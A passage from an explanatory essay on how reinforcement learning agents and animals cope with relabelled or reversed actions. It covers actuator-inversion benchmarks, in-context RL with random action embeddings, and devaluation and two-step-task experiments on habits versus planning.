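The agents in CREATE never had to discover what a new tool does, because the researchers gave them recordings of it. If an experimenter relabels an agent's actions and gives no description, the agent can find out what they do only by using them. It has to try an action, remember what it did and what happened next, and choose differently for the rest of the episode. Relabelling without a description is the hardest way to vary actions because the agent can fail at any of these steps.

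*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to borrowing a colleague's laptop and finding that the trackpad scrolls the wrong way. A movement practised for years now produces the wrong result every time, and trying harder doesn't help.

### Why an agent without memory can only compromise

In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its action differs from a hidden bit, and no reward if they match.

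This is the simplest version of the problem of the two buttons with no light. An agent without memory that chooses action 1 with probability p gets an average reward of p per step when the bit is 0, and 1 − p when the bit is 1. If both values are equally likely, its average reward is 1/2 whatever p is. An agent with memory needs only one guess to find out which action is rewarded.

Benad and colleagues prove a similar limit for movement. In what they call actuator inversion, a hidden switch reverses every push, so that a command to go right moves the agent left. Write J(π) for the total reward that a memoryless policy π earns with normal wiring, and −π for the same policy with all its pushes reversed. Using π with inverted wiring has the same result as using −π with normal wiring. If both wirings are equally common, π therefore averages

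[J(π) + J(−π)] / 2

A policy that reaches the goal might earn 80. Its reverse pushes away from the goal and earns about 0, so the average is about 40. More generally, if the combined return of a policy and its reverse, J(π) + J(−π), never exceeds some limit, then no memoryless policy can average more than half that limit. The result doesn't apply to tasks where a policy and its reverse can both do well.

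### When a compromise is good enough

Domain randomization means training an agent in many versions of an environment without telling it which one it is in. Designers vary things like a robot's mass or the friction of the floor to get policies that don't depend on the details of one simulator. Biedenkapp notes that such agents have to learn what works well on average, so they often aren't the best in any particular version.

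A policy that averages over conditions can still work well. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents to drive a simulated car whose payload could sit off-centre. The payload stayed in place during every test. Agents that couldn't see its position scored 104 if it had also stayed in place during each training episode, and 592 if it had moved on the best schedule the researchers found. Agents that could see its position failed under both kinds of training. In this case, one way of driving could cope with many payload positions, so the agent didn't need to work out where the payload was.

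Mráz and Biedenkapp also warn that randomizing too widely can make an agent unlearn good behaviour, because some of the environments may require opposite solutions. Relabelling the actions creates environments that conflict in this way.

### Fourteen environments with hidden wiring

Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to separate the cases where a compromise works from those where it doesn't. Its main set has 14 environments, with tasks such as pushing a point mass to a goal, balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot run, and reaching for a target with a jointed arm.

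Every episode has a context, a pair of hidden settings that stay the same until the episode ends. For the point mass, one setting is its mass and the other is a switch that can reverse the pushes. In some environments the switch swaps two controls instead, such as the arm's shoulder and wrist. Nine of the 14 environments have contexts that require incompatible behaviour. The other five vary only physical quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength, and one policy can do reasonably well in all their contexts.

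Each agent trained on 20 contexts. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on those 20, on 20 new contexts from the same range, and on 20 with physical settings outside that range. The goal and the rule for reward never changed. They compared these agents, among others:

- Domain randomization, with no memory and no information about the context.
- Amago-2, a recurrent meta-learner. It carries a running memory from step to step and learns from reward what to keep in it.
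- DMA, which condenses recent steps into a short summary. It trains the summary by using it to predict how the state will change, and then gives it to the policy as an extra input.
- DMA*-SH, the researchers' own method, which also learns its summary by prediction but uses it to change some of the policy's weights.
- Concat, an agent that receives the true context as an extra input.
- Decision Adapter, which also receives the true context and uses it to change weights.

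Scores run from 0 to 1. The first two score columns pool all three sets of contexts, and the last covers only contexts with settings outside the training range.

| Agent | One policy can serve all contexts | Contexts need incompatible behaviour | Incompatible, outside the training range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Amago-2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DMA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
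| DMA*-SH | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Concat (told the context) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter (told the context) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

When one policy could serve all contexts, domain randomization did about as well as an agent that was told the context. It did far worse than every other agent in the table when the contexts conflicted.

On the point mass, the randomized agent's compromise between normal and reversed wiring scored lower than assuming one wiring probably would have. In the training contexts, domain randomization scored 72 out of 100 when only mass and friction varied, but 17 when the switch could reverse the pushes. DMA*-SH scored 78 with the switch. An agent that always assumed normal wiring and was right half the time would presumably earn about half of DMA*-SH's score, or 39.

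### What memory adds, and what prediction adds

Most of the improvement came with Amago-2, which has memory and raised the score from 0.41 to 0.73. It learns only from reward, so it has to discover that the effects of its actions can change and that it can use its past actions to work out how. Memory may not explain the whole gain, because Amago-2 also uses a different learning algorithm and has many more weights than the other agents.

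It also used its memory better on some tasks than on others. With the running robot it scored 488 in the training contexts, about the same as DMA*-SH (484) and well above domain randomization (319). On the pole-balancing task it scored 667, barely more than domain randomization (658) and far below DMA*-SH (972). Relabelling gives an agent a reason to remember what its actions did, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

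DMA also learns by predicting, but its score of 0.72 is no better than Amago-2's, so prediction alone does not explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.80. DMA*-SH scores 0.08 higher than DMA because of how it uses its summary and some changes that make the summary more stable.

DMA*-SH works in four steps:

1. An encoder reads a random fifth of the agent's recent steps. For each step it gets the state, the action and the resulting change of state.
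2. It condenses them into eight numbers.
3. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for other networks, turns the eight numbers into a small set of weights.
4. Those weights go into three networks at once: one that predicts the next change of state, one that scores actions, and the policy.

Prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork. Reward trains the scoring network and the rest of the policy, but the researchers block it from changing the encoder or the hypernetwork. When they let the policy's training signal reach the hypernetwork, returns fell to nearly zero in the environments they tried that had incompatible contexts. They explain that a wrong guess about what the actions do makes early rewards misleading, whereas every step gives the agent something to predict. The result shows that prediction can keep reward training from overwriting an agent's record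 of what its actions do. It doesn't show that the agent needs prediction, since Amago-2 managed without it.

Network design may partly explain why agents that were told the context did worse than one that had to infer it. Reversing a push means multiplying it by −1, but Concat feeds the context as an extra input to a standard network, which weights its inputs and adds them. Benad and colleagues prove that such a network can't exactly reproduce the product of a state and a context over a continuous range, while a network whose weights depend on the context can. A standard network with enough units can get as close as needed, so the theorem concerns how hard the task is to learn. Decision Adapter, which is told the context and uses it to change its weights, closed half of the gap between Concat and DMA*-SH.

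DMA*-SH predicts what its actions do because the researchers gave it a network for that purpose and trained the network separately from reward. The relabelling didn't make it predict, so the agent doesn't support the view that changing actions forces reasoning from outcomes. It also doesn't use the predictions to compare actions. It chooses with an ordinary model-free policy, though the policy's weights depend on the same eight numbers. The agent in CREATE likewise left its decoder unused.

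### Two wirings, both familiar

The held-out contexts have new masses, pole lengths and arm lengths, but the switch has the same two positions as in training. An agent can therefore pass by recognizing the switch's position and using the behaviour it learned for that position.

The eight-number summaries look like what such an agent would produce. For the point mass, Benad and colleagues compared the directions of the average summaries for different contexts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Contexts with the same wiring scored close to 1.0 however much the mass differed, while contexts with opposite wiring scored between 0.14 and 0.23. The agent had kept the position of the switch and discarded most of the information about mass. During training, its reward rose sharply when the summaries began to reveal the switch reliably, and what it later learned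 about mass brought no further gain. With the arm, by contrast, information about length kept accumulating, and performance kept improving with it.

One environment has more than two wirings. The agent has to keep a number x near zero, and its action a changes x at the rate

c₁a + c₂a²

where c₁ and c₂ are hidden. If x is too high, a small negative action will bring it down when c₁ is positive, but the agent needs a positive action when c₁ is negative. In training, both coefficients lay between −5 and 5. For the hardest test, the researchers drew them from between 5 and 10 in size, with either sign. DMA*-SH scored 173 out of 200, Amago-2 scored 148, and domain randomization 63. Concat, which received the exact coefficients, scored only 126, perhaps because it had never seen numbers that large.

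This is the best evidence in the benchmark that agents can adjust to action effects they haven't encountered before. But the direction of the correct action depends mostly on the sign of c₁, and both signs occurred in training. A harder test, like the one suggested for the seven buttons, would swap the controls in ways that didn't occur in training.

An agent also needs little initiative to discover a reversal, because almost any push reveals it and, in training, the encoder starts with a record of random actions. An agent with dozens of actions, each with an unrelated effect, would have to choose what to try.

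### A new name for every action at every training step

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, had already studied agents with that many actions. They started from Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues developed in 2022. In this method, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is trained to predict the next action from a long record of observations, actions and rewards. The training records come from a reinforcement learning algorithm as it gradually improves at a task. After learning to imitate many such records, the transformer also improves as its own record grows, even though its weights no longer change. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and it is a form of meta-learning.

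The transformer's last layer has one output for each action, and in training each output always has the same effect. When Sinii and colleagues shuffled the actions after training, or replaced them with new ones, its success rate dropped. They also tried shuffling the actions in the training data, but the resulting transformer did slightly worse on shuffled actions than one trained on ordinary data.

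This counts against the idea that varying the actions is enough to make an agent learn what they do. Amago-2 did learn to handle reversals from varied training alone, but it only had to distinguish two wirings, while fifty actions can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the designer must build the network to ignore the order of actions, though they tried this with only one older architecture and one environment.

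Their own version, Headless-AD, removes the last layer. At every training step, it assigns each action a new random embedding and uses it throughout the record. The embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so none resembles another. The vector that meant "up, up, left" at one training step may mean "down, stay, right" at the next. Unlike the embeddings in CREATE, which carried information about tools, these carry no information about the actions, so the transformer can learn what an action does only from the record.

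The input begins with the embeddings of all available actions, so the transformer can choose an action it hasn't tried. Its output is also a vector. The agent measures the similarity between this vector and each action's embedding. It can then turn the similarities into probabilities, as the agent in CREATE did with its scores.

This procedure does not depend on the number or order of actions, and every training step already relabels them, so shuffling them does not make the task harder for Headless-AD.

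### Fifty actions for training and 75 for the test

The main environment, Darkroom, is a grid with a hidden goal cell. The agent sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward of 1 if it passes through the goal, which ends the episode. Each action is a sequence of three moves, chosen from up, down, left, right and staying put, so there are 5³ = 125 actions. Sinii and colleagues picked 50 at random for training and kept the other 75 for testing. They also tested on goals that hadn't occurred in training.

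Headless-AD did about as well with the 75 new actions, and with all 125 together, as with the 50 it had trained on. The researchers had to retrain the older transformer before it could run with the larger sets, and even then Headless-AD did better.

The researchers also trained Headless-AD on problems with 4 to 20 slot machines and then tested it on problems with up to 50. The table gives scores for Headless-AD and three altered versions. On the slot machine problems, a score of 0 matches a random player and 1 matches Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that produced the training records. The Darkroom column gives the average success rate over all sets of actions.

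| Version | Darkroom | 20 machines | 30 machines | 40 machines | 50 machines | Average number of machines tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headless-AD | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 19.3 |
| No list of actions | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 22.3 |
| Trained to copy embeddings exactly | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Embeddings not at right angles | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 23.8 |

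Without the list, the agent still tried many machines but had trouble choosing particular ones, and this lowered its performance more as the number of machines grew. In Darkroom the drop was small, perhaps because the agent plays many episodes and eventually tries every action.

Ordinary training makes the output similar to the right embedding and dissimilar to all the others, but the third version only had to reproduce the right one as closely as possible. It tried between two and three slot machines on average and then stuck with them. It scored well above a random player, but Sinii and colleagues found that it didn't improve during play. An agent can therefore score moderately well with relabelled actions while hardly experimenting to find out what they do.

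All four versions used random embeddings, so the table doesn't show how much the redrawing itself contributes.

The random split in Darkroom also made the test easier than it sounds, because different actions can have the same effect. For example, "up, stay, stay" and "stay, stay, up" end in the same cell. On an open grid, the 125 actions have only 25 end points, so many of the test actions must share an end point with a training action. In a stricter version, the agent trained with actions that moved it zero, one or three cells from where it began, and the test used actions that moved it two. Its performance fell slightly but stayed far above chance. This stricter test gives better evidence than the benchmark that an agent can learn to use effects it hasn't met before.

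### Finding what pays without learning what it does

An agent can succeed in Darkroom without working out what its actions do, so its success rate doesn't show whether it has. It can try actions until it happens to pass through the goal, then repeat whatever it did in that episode. Or it might have learned where each action takes it, which would let it search the grid systematically for the goal.

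The training records make the first reading more likely. In Darkroom they came from Q-learning, so Headless-AD learned to imitate a model-free algorithm. It imitates the process of learning a habit, but faster and with frozen weights. Slot machines have no effects except their payoffs, so there is nothing else to learn about them. Sinii and colleagues also trained a version on slot machines whose payoffs depended on a changing situation, and it did reasonably well on ordinary ones, as we would expect if it had learned a fairly general way of finding out which action is rewarded.

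A transformer doesn't necessarily work like the algorithm it imitates, so none of this proves that Headless-AD lacks a model of its actions. But the experiments give no reason to assume it has one. The researchers point out that an agent that learns by trying things, as Headless-AD does, may do something harmful before it finds out that it shouldn't.

### Vintix II and the missing next observation

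More recent work has applied in-context reinforcement learning to a much wider range of tasks. In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving, heating systems and industrial control, and held out 46 tasks for testing. The transformer learns to predict what an expert would do in a given situation, using a collection of earlier experiences from the same task.

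It did well on many of the tasks it hadn't trained on. With a prompt of expert examples, it matched the expert in driving and in a set of control problems. In two domains about energy use in buildings, it reached 92% and 78% of the expert's level, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well when it started without examples and relied on its own experience. In a set of robot-arm tasks with new goal positions, it reached 85% without examples. So it can adapt to some changes of goal within a familiar task, provided it sees rewards.

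We can learn little about relabelled actions from these results, because none of the test tasks reassigns the controls. They differ from the training tasks in gravity, weather, road layout or the object to handle. Polubarov and colleagues group the tasks by the format of their actions and observations, and give each group its own networks for reading inputs and producing outputs. The model couldn't attempt one test task because no training task shared its format, so the researchers gave the model a score of 0 on that task. They describe transfer to entirely new domains as an open problem.

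Each experience in the prompt consists of an observation, an action and a reward. The original method also included the next observation, but Polubarov and colleagues left it out because it made no difference to performance. They also put the experiences in random order. The prompt therefore contains no direct record of what an action did to the environment, only of the reward it earned. An agent that passes dozens of new tasks on this information must be relying on what it learned in training, what the expert did, and which actions earned reward. If someone reversed its controls, it would have to discover the reversal from reward alone.

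The model learned only from records of control tasks, unlike the language models that people now test on games with unexplained rules.

### What would survive a change of goal

Suppose an agent with the two buttons has found that A means Go, and a display then shows that Up no longer gives a reward. The agent's next action depends on what it learned from relabelled actions.

| What the agent has learned | With a labelling it has never met | When Up stops paying |
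| --- | --- | --- |
| To recognize a few known modes | May have no suitable response | Keeps pressing A, the stored response for this mode |
| To find out which action pays | Tries actions until it finds one that pays | Keeps pressing A until low rewards lead it to try B |
| What each action does | Tries actions and records their effects | Presses B at once, if it consults its knowledge when choosing |

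If the goal changes, only knowledge of effects remains fully useful, because action A still leads to state 2 even if state 2 is no longer the goal. An agent that has learned to search for rewarded actions can use the same method, but it has to start the search again. It might adjust quickly, and on a two-step task from psychology, some meta-trained agents respond to changes in reward much as a planner would. An agent that recognizes modes can still tell which mode it is in, but its stored responses all serve the old goal.

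On this evidence, Headless-AD has most likely learned to find out which action earns reward. DMA*-SH combines the other two, with a policy that behaves as if it recognizes modes and a predictor that holds information about what each push does. That information would still be valid if the goal changed, but the policy has no input for a new goal.

The three views' predictions mostly fit these results, so the results can't show which view is right. The sceptics predict that agents cope only with labellings close to those in training, which seems too pessimistic for Headless-AD, whose labels are new every time. But Headless-AD's success fits the third view, that such training teaches an agent how to reach a fixed kind of reward, at least as well as it fits the first.

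Benad and colleagues already have most of what a better test would need. After training the running robot to go forward with normal and inverted wiring, an experimenter could reward running backward instead. One copy of the agent would keep using its policy with learning switched off, and should keep running forward. Another copy would get the new reward rule and choose by running its predictor on several possible actions. If this copy ran backward under both wirings, its knowledge of what its actions do would have carried over to the new goal. It might still fail because a predictor trained almost entirely on forward running may be wrong about the effects of running backward.

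## What tests on animals and people show, and how habits can pass them

For decades, psychologists have trained animals to work for a reward and then changed what the reward is worth, a step missing from the experiments on trained agents. They have also varied how many actions an animal has, which cues go with those actions and what the actions lead to. Animals don't have to be taught to choose by consequences. A rat that has recently learned to press a lever for food usually presses less once the food loses its value. It usually takes a lot of practice before the rat keeps pressing regardless of the food's value. The question for animals is therefore whether varied actions keep a habit from forming.

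### Two levers and two foods

Whether practice produces a habit depends partly on how the animal earns its rewards. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next press delivers it, so pressing faster earns little extra. Habits tend to form sooner on these schedules than on ones that deliver food after a certain number of presses.

In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats long training on such a schedule, with an average delay of 60 seconds. One group had two levers available together, each producing a different food. Another group had one lever for one food and received the other food free. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rats with two levers still responded to devaluation, while the rats with one lever had formed a habit. Both groups ate both foods, so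 variety of food can't explain the difference. Colwill and Rescorla had also found that rats trained on two actions with two outcomes stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when they learned the actions in separate sessions.

One explanation is that a second lever helps a rat keep track of what each lever does. A rat with one lever ends up pressing and getting food at a steady rate, so it sees little evidence that pressing affects how much food it gets. A rat that moves between two levers gets each food only while it works the lever that produces it. This favours the view that randomizing an agent's actions makes it choose by consequences, because a wider choice of actions would keep giving the animal evidence about what they do.

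Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether rats need both levers at once. They showed the levers one at a time, so the rats never chose between them in training. They also varied how quickly food became available and how much the rats earned in total. To devalue a food, they paired it with an injection that causes nausea, then tested the rats without giving any food. Each experiment used 24 rats. The levers produced different foods in the first two experiments and the same food in the third.

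| Experiment | Average delay before food was available | Rewards earned per lever | Did rats press less after devaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 seconds | About 700 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | About 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | About 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | About 700 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 seconds | About 235 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 seconds | About 700 | Yes |

Only frequent rewards combined with long training produced a habit. This fits the rule proposed by Keramati and colleagues, under which deliberating forgoes more reward when rewards come quickly and helps less after a lot of practice. But the evidence for the one habit in the table is weak. In the first experiment, the two groups' responses to devaluation did not differ significantly (p = 0.09).

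The rats kept choosing by consequences even when they didn't have both levers at once. But if the first experiment is right, two levers with two foods don't always prevent a habit.

### A lever that comes and goes

In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, each lever stayed in the chamber for five minutes at a time. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) presented the lever much more briefly in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*. The lever slid into the chamber, the rat's fifth press earned a reward, and the lever slid out again. A minute later it slid back in, and this cycle repeated 30 times per session. Some rats worked for sugar water and others for grain pellets.

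Before each test, the rats had an hour to eat or drink their fill of either the reward they had worked for or a different one. They could then press the lever, but it gave no rewards. The table leaves out a small first experiment, in which six rats worked for sucrose and seven for pellets. Those rats responded to devaluation after one session with the five-press rule but no longer clearly did so after six sessions.

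| Lever | Reward | Number of rats | Sessions before each test | Did rats press less after devaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comes and goes | Sucrose | 5 | 5, 17 and 43 | Not reliably over the three tests |
| Comes and goes | Pellets | 5 | 5, 17 and 43 | Yes |
| Comes and goes | Sucrose | 11 | 5 and 15 | No |
| Comes and goes | Sucrose | 12 | 5 | No |
| Comes and goes | Pellets | 11 | 5 | Yes |
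| Always present | Sucrose | 10 | 5, 22 and 43 | Yes |

The sucrose rats formed a habit when the lever came and went, but not when it was always there. During training, rats with the permanent lever kept checking the food port before they had finished their five presses, while rats with the lever that came and went soon stopped checking and pressed five times in a quick, regular burst.

But the rats with the permanent lever were in a separate experiment, and they set their own pace, whereas the others had to wait a minute between rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the lever's arrival caused the difference.

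The results with pellets are inconsistent. The 11 pellet rats that passed the devaluation test later failed two others. They pressed as much as before after three days in which free pellets arrived between trials, and they kept pressing after the researchers had made them averse to pellets. They may have passed the devaluation test because a large meal of pellets made them less hungry in general, so they would have pressed less for any food. The free rewards didn't change the sucrose rats' pressing either, so that test may have been too weak. But a second group of pellet rats also kept pressing after becoming averse to pellets, which suggests that the pellet rats had habits too.

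If the sucrose result is right, an action that is available only some of the time can come to be triggered by its own availability, which weakens the idea that removing actions keeps an agent from relying on triggered responses. But habit could easily handle the changes in availability in this experiment. The rats had no other way to earn a reward when the lever was missing, and pressing was always right when it was present. They never had to act differently in one place because an action was missing in another, as an agent must when it decides whether to go to a state where Up may be unavailable.

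### Predictable rewards and familiar cues

Mark Bouton's laboratory studied why cues sometimes produce habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. Food became available after an average of 30 seconds, so about half of the tones ended without food. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still responded to devaluation. Without tones, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit.

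The researchers then compared rats that could earn food during every tone with rats that could earn it during only half of them, and gave both groups the same number of rewarded presses. Only the rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit. The result was the same with six-second tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is fully predictable, and that actions they don't pay attention to become habits.

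When the cue was a lever sliding into the chamber, habits formed whether or not food was predictable. Bouton suggests that the lever may be so noticeable that a few unrewarded trials do little to weaken it as a cue. Uncertainty about the reward can therefore keep a rat choosing by consequences, but the arrival of the lever itself seems able to override this effect.

Rats that had practised one action for a long time began responding to devaluation again when researchers taught them a second action in a different chamber, alternating with the last sessions of the first. But follow-up experiments found that unexpected free food in the other chamber had the same effect without a new action. When an experiment adds an action, any effect may therefore be due to the new rewards and surprises that usually come with a new action.

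### Two levers whose roles depend on a cue

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, gave 20 rats two levers and two cues. Only the left lever produced sugar pellets during one cue, and only the right lever during the other, with the pairing varied between rats. This is much like relabelling two buttons and using a light to show which one means Go. A Q-learner can handle that task by keeping a separate set of scores for each state of the light.

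The rats behaved similarly. After six sessions on interval schedules, half of them learned to associate the pellets with nausea. In a test without pellets, they still pressed the correct lever for each cue, about as much as the other half did. When the pellets came back, the rats with the aversion pressed less and left more pellets uneaten, so the devaluation had worked. They had learned two habits, and the cue determined which one they performed.

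A second experiment with 23 rats changed only the last three sessions. The rats could still earn pellets every time one cue was presented, but only half of the times the other was. Devaluation then reduced pressing during the unreliable cue but not during the reliable one. The same rats therefore chose by consequences during one cue and by habit during the other, even though both cues involved the same food and the same two levers.

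An older experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1990), which Turner and Balleine describe, went further in relabelling the actions. Under one cue, the first action earned food 1 and the second earned food 2. Under another cue, the foods were swapped. After one food lost its value, the rats chose the action that produced the other food under the current cue. They can't have had only a stored response for each cue, because the correct response had changed.

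In both experiments, the effect of each action depended on the cue, but only the rats that earned two different foods chose by consequences. This fits the third view, since an animal that can earn two outcomes has a reason to remember which action leads to which. The comparison is limited, though, because Turner and Balleine also made the rewards more consistent than many earlier researchers had, which encourages habits. And in the third experiment by Hu and colleagues, rats that earned the same food from both levers were still sensitive to devaluation.

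### The two-step task

Devaluation tests give researchers very little data, because an animal soon learns that the action no longer produces anything. In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced a task for people that distinguishes planning from cached values over hundreds of ordinary choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) describe its design in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to a "left" state 70% of the time and a "right" state 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In each state the person chooses between two more options, each of which may pay money. Each option's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

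The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the left and right states both have a value of 0.5. The person chooses A, lands on the right, which is unusual, and gets a reward. With a learning rate of one half, the value of the right state rises to 0.75. A planner then works out the value of each option:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B because B is the better way to reach the right state. A model-free learner that scores A and B by the rewards that follow them gives A a higher score and repeats A. Unrewarded trials have the opposite effect. The table shows what each kind of learner tends to do on the next trial.

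| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Repeats its choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats its choice |

People usually show a mixture. A reward makes them more likely to repeat their choice, but less so after a rare transition.

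Planning brings no extra reward on this task. Kool and colleagues simulated agents that relied on planning to different degrees, with a wide range of learning rates, and found no relationship between planning and reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already compared the best version of a model-free agent with the best version of a planner. The model-free agent received a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, while random choices at both steps would be rewarded on 50%. The transitions and rewards depend so much on chance that a better first choice hardly increases reward.

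So people can't be planning on this task because it earns them more. Akam and colleagues point out that experimenters usually explain the transitions in advance, which may encourage people to use them. But when Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning earned more, people relied on it more than in the original. This supports the part of the third view that concerns the advantages and disadvantages of planning, because a learner that already knows how to plan does so more when planning earns more.

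### Four stored responses that look like planning

Akam and colleagues also studied a simpler version of the task that suits animals better. Choosing A leads to the left side 80% of the time, and choosing B leads to the right side 80% of the time. Only one action is available on each side. One side gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Planning is worthwhile in this version, because the planner gets a reward on 64.9% of trials and the ordinary model-free agent on 59.4%.

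But there is also more to gain from a clever habit. One of their agents treats the end of the last trial as a cue, and learns a response to each of the four things that can happen:

- reward on the left: choose A
- no reward on the left: choose B
- reward on the right: choose B
- no reward on the right: choose A

These four responses reproduce the planner's column in the table exactly. If the agent chooses A, lands on the right by a rare transition and gets a reward, its third response is to choose B. It learns the responses from reward alone, by a model-free method, and never predicts where A or B will take it. Once learned, the responses don't need to change when the better side changes. Within a block of trials, the agent picks the better option 80% of the time and earns a reward on about 60% of trials.

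Researchers can detect this agent because only the last trial affects its choice, while a planner's estimates build up over many trials. A second agent, which is much harder to detect, assumes that either the left or the right is currently the good side and uses all its recent rewards to estimate which. It then looks up the response, which is A if the left is probably good and B if the right is. Akam and colleagues found that this agent earned about as much reward as the planner and behaved almost the same way. They could tell the two apart by fitting models to very large sets of simulated choices, but warned that this would be harder with real animals.

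The second agent infers a fact about the world that it can't see, which is more sophisticated than reacting to a light or a lever. But it then uses a stored response to that fact, so its choice is still a habit in the sense that matters here. It has no record that A leads to the left. If the left state gave one food and the right state another, and the experimenter then made the left food worthless without changing how often either state gave food, the agent would keep choosing as before.

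There is some evidence that people develop similar habits. A demanding second task normally interferes with planning, but after extensive practice on the two-step task, people showed the planning pattern even while doing one. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a stored response to an inferred state.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to train a network with memory on many episodes of a two-step task. After they froze its weights, the network still showed the planning pattern, so model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. But the transitions in their version of the task never changed. The network could therefore have produced the pattern without predicting where its actions would lead, by using its memory to work out which side was good and then giving the matching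 response.

### Mice with fixed and reversing transitions

In 2015, Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions from time to time as a remedy. If A sometimes leads mostly to the left and sometimes mostly to the right, the rule "the left is good, so choose A" is wrong half the time. A planner only has to update its estimate of where A leads.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) tested mice on a hidden relabelling of actions in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A mouse first poked its nose into a top or bottom port. Then a left or right port lit up, and poking it sometimes delivered water. In one set of conditions, the top port led to the left port 80% of the time, and the bottom port led to the right port just as often. In the other, these were swapped. The side more likely to give water also changed, independently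 of the transitions. The main data came from 17 mice and 230,237 trials.

The researchers compared this with a version in which the transitions stayed fixed and only the rewards changed. The two versions produced very different behaviour.

| | Fixed transitions | Reversing transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the better side changed | Mice adapted much faster | Mice adapted slowly |
| Effect of a reward on the next choice | Depended strongly on whether the transition was common or rare | Made mice repeat their choice after either kind of transition |
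| Effect of a common transition by itself | Not reported in the comparison | Made mice repeat their choice |
| Overall pattern | Looked strongly like planning | Looked like a mixture of planning and cached values, with other influences |

The mice whose actions had fixed effects looked like planners, and those whose actions had changing effects looked less so. This seems at first to contradict the view that changing what actions do forces an agent to reason from outcomes.

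Akam and colleagues offer three explanations. Both groups may have planned, with planning influencing choices more when the transitions were fixed. But a planner can cope with a change in rewards or in transitions about equally well, so this doesn't explain why the groups behaved so differently. The mice with fixed transitions may instead have inferred which side was good and looked up a stored response. Or they may have used a successor representation, which adjusts quickly to new rewards but not to new transitions. Under the last two explanations, the group that looked most like planners wasn't planning, and the reversals kept the other group from using the same shortcut.

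The mice with reversing transitions were using more than the rewards that followed each central port. Reversing either the transitions or the rewards swaps the two central ports' chances of leading to water, which are 68% and 32%. A learner that tracks only those chances should adapt equally fast to both kinds of reversal. The mice adapted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did, with time constants of 17.6 and 22.7 trials. This doesn't prove that they were planning, because a model-free learner that also stores a value for each side could show the same difference.

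Brain recordings are better evidence. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, carried information about which side a mouse's choice was likely to lead to, and responded differently when the transition was rare. In some mice, the researchers used light to silence this region between the end of one trial and the next choice. These mice no longer used the last transition to guide their choice, but they were still more likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded. So the mice learned where their actions led and used this when choosing, alongside a simpler system that repeated rewarded choices.

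The better side changed in both groups, so both had practice at tracking what each outcome was worth. The comparison more directly tests whether reversing the transitions adds anything to that practice, and it doesn't settle how changing actions affects a learner with a fixed goal. Reversing the transitions seems to make one kind of habit useless, but the mice with reversals still relied partly on cached values.

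Reversals don't exclude every stored response either. The right choice now depends on two hidden facts, which side is good and where the top port leads. The mouse should choose the top port if it leads to the good side, and otherwise the bottom port. A learner that inferred both facts could still look up the answer in a table with four entries, one for each combination. Akam and colleagues accept this, and say only that such a strategy becomes considerably more complicated.

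### Habits as compressed behaviour

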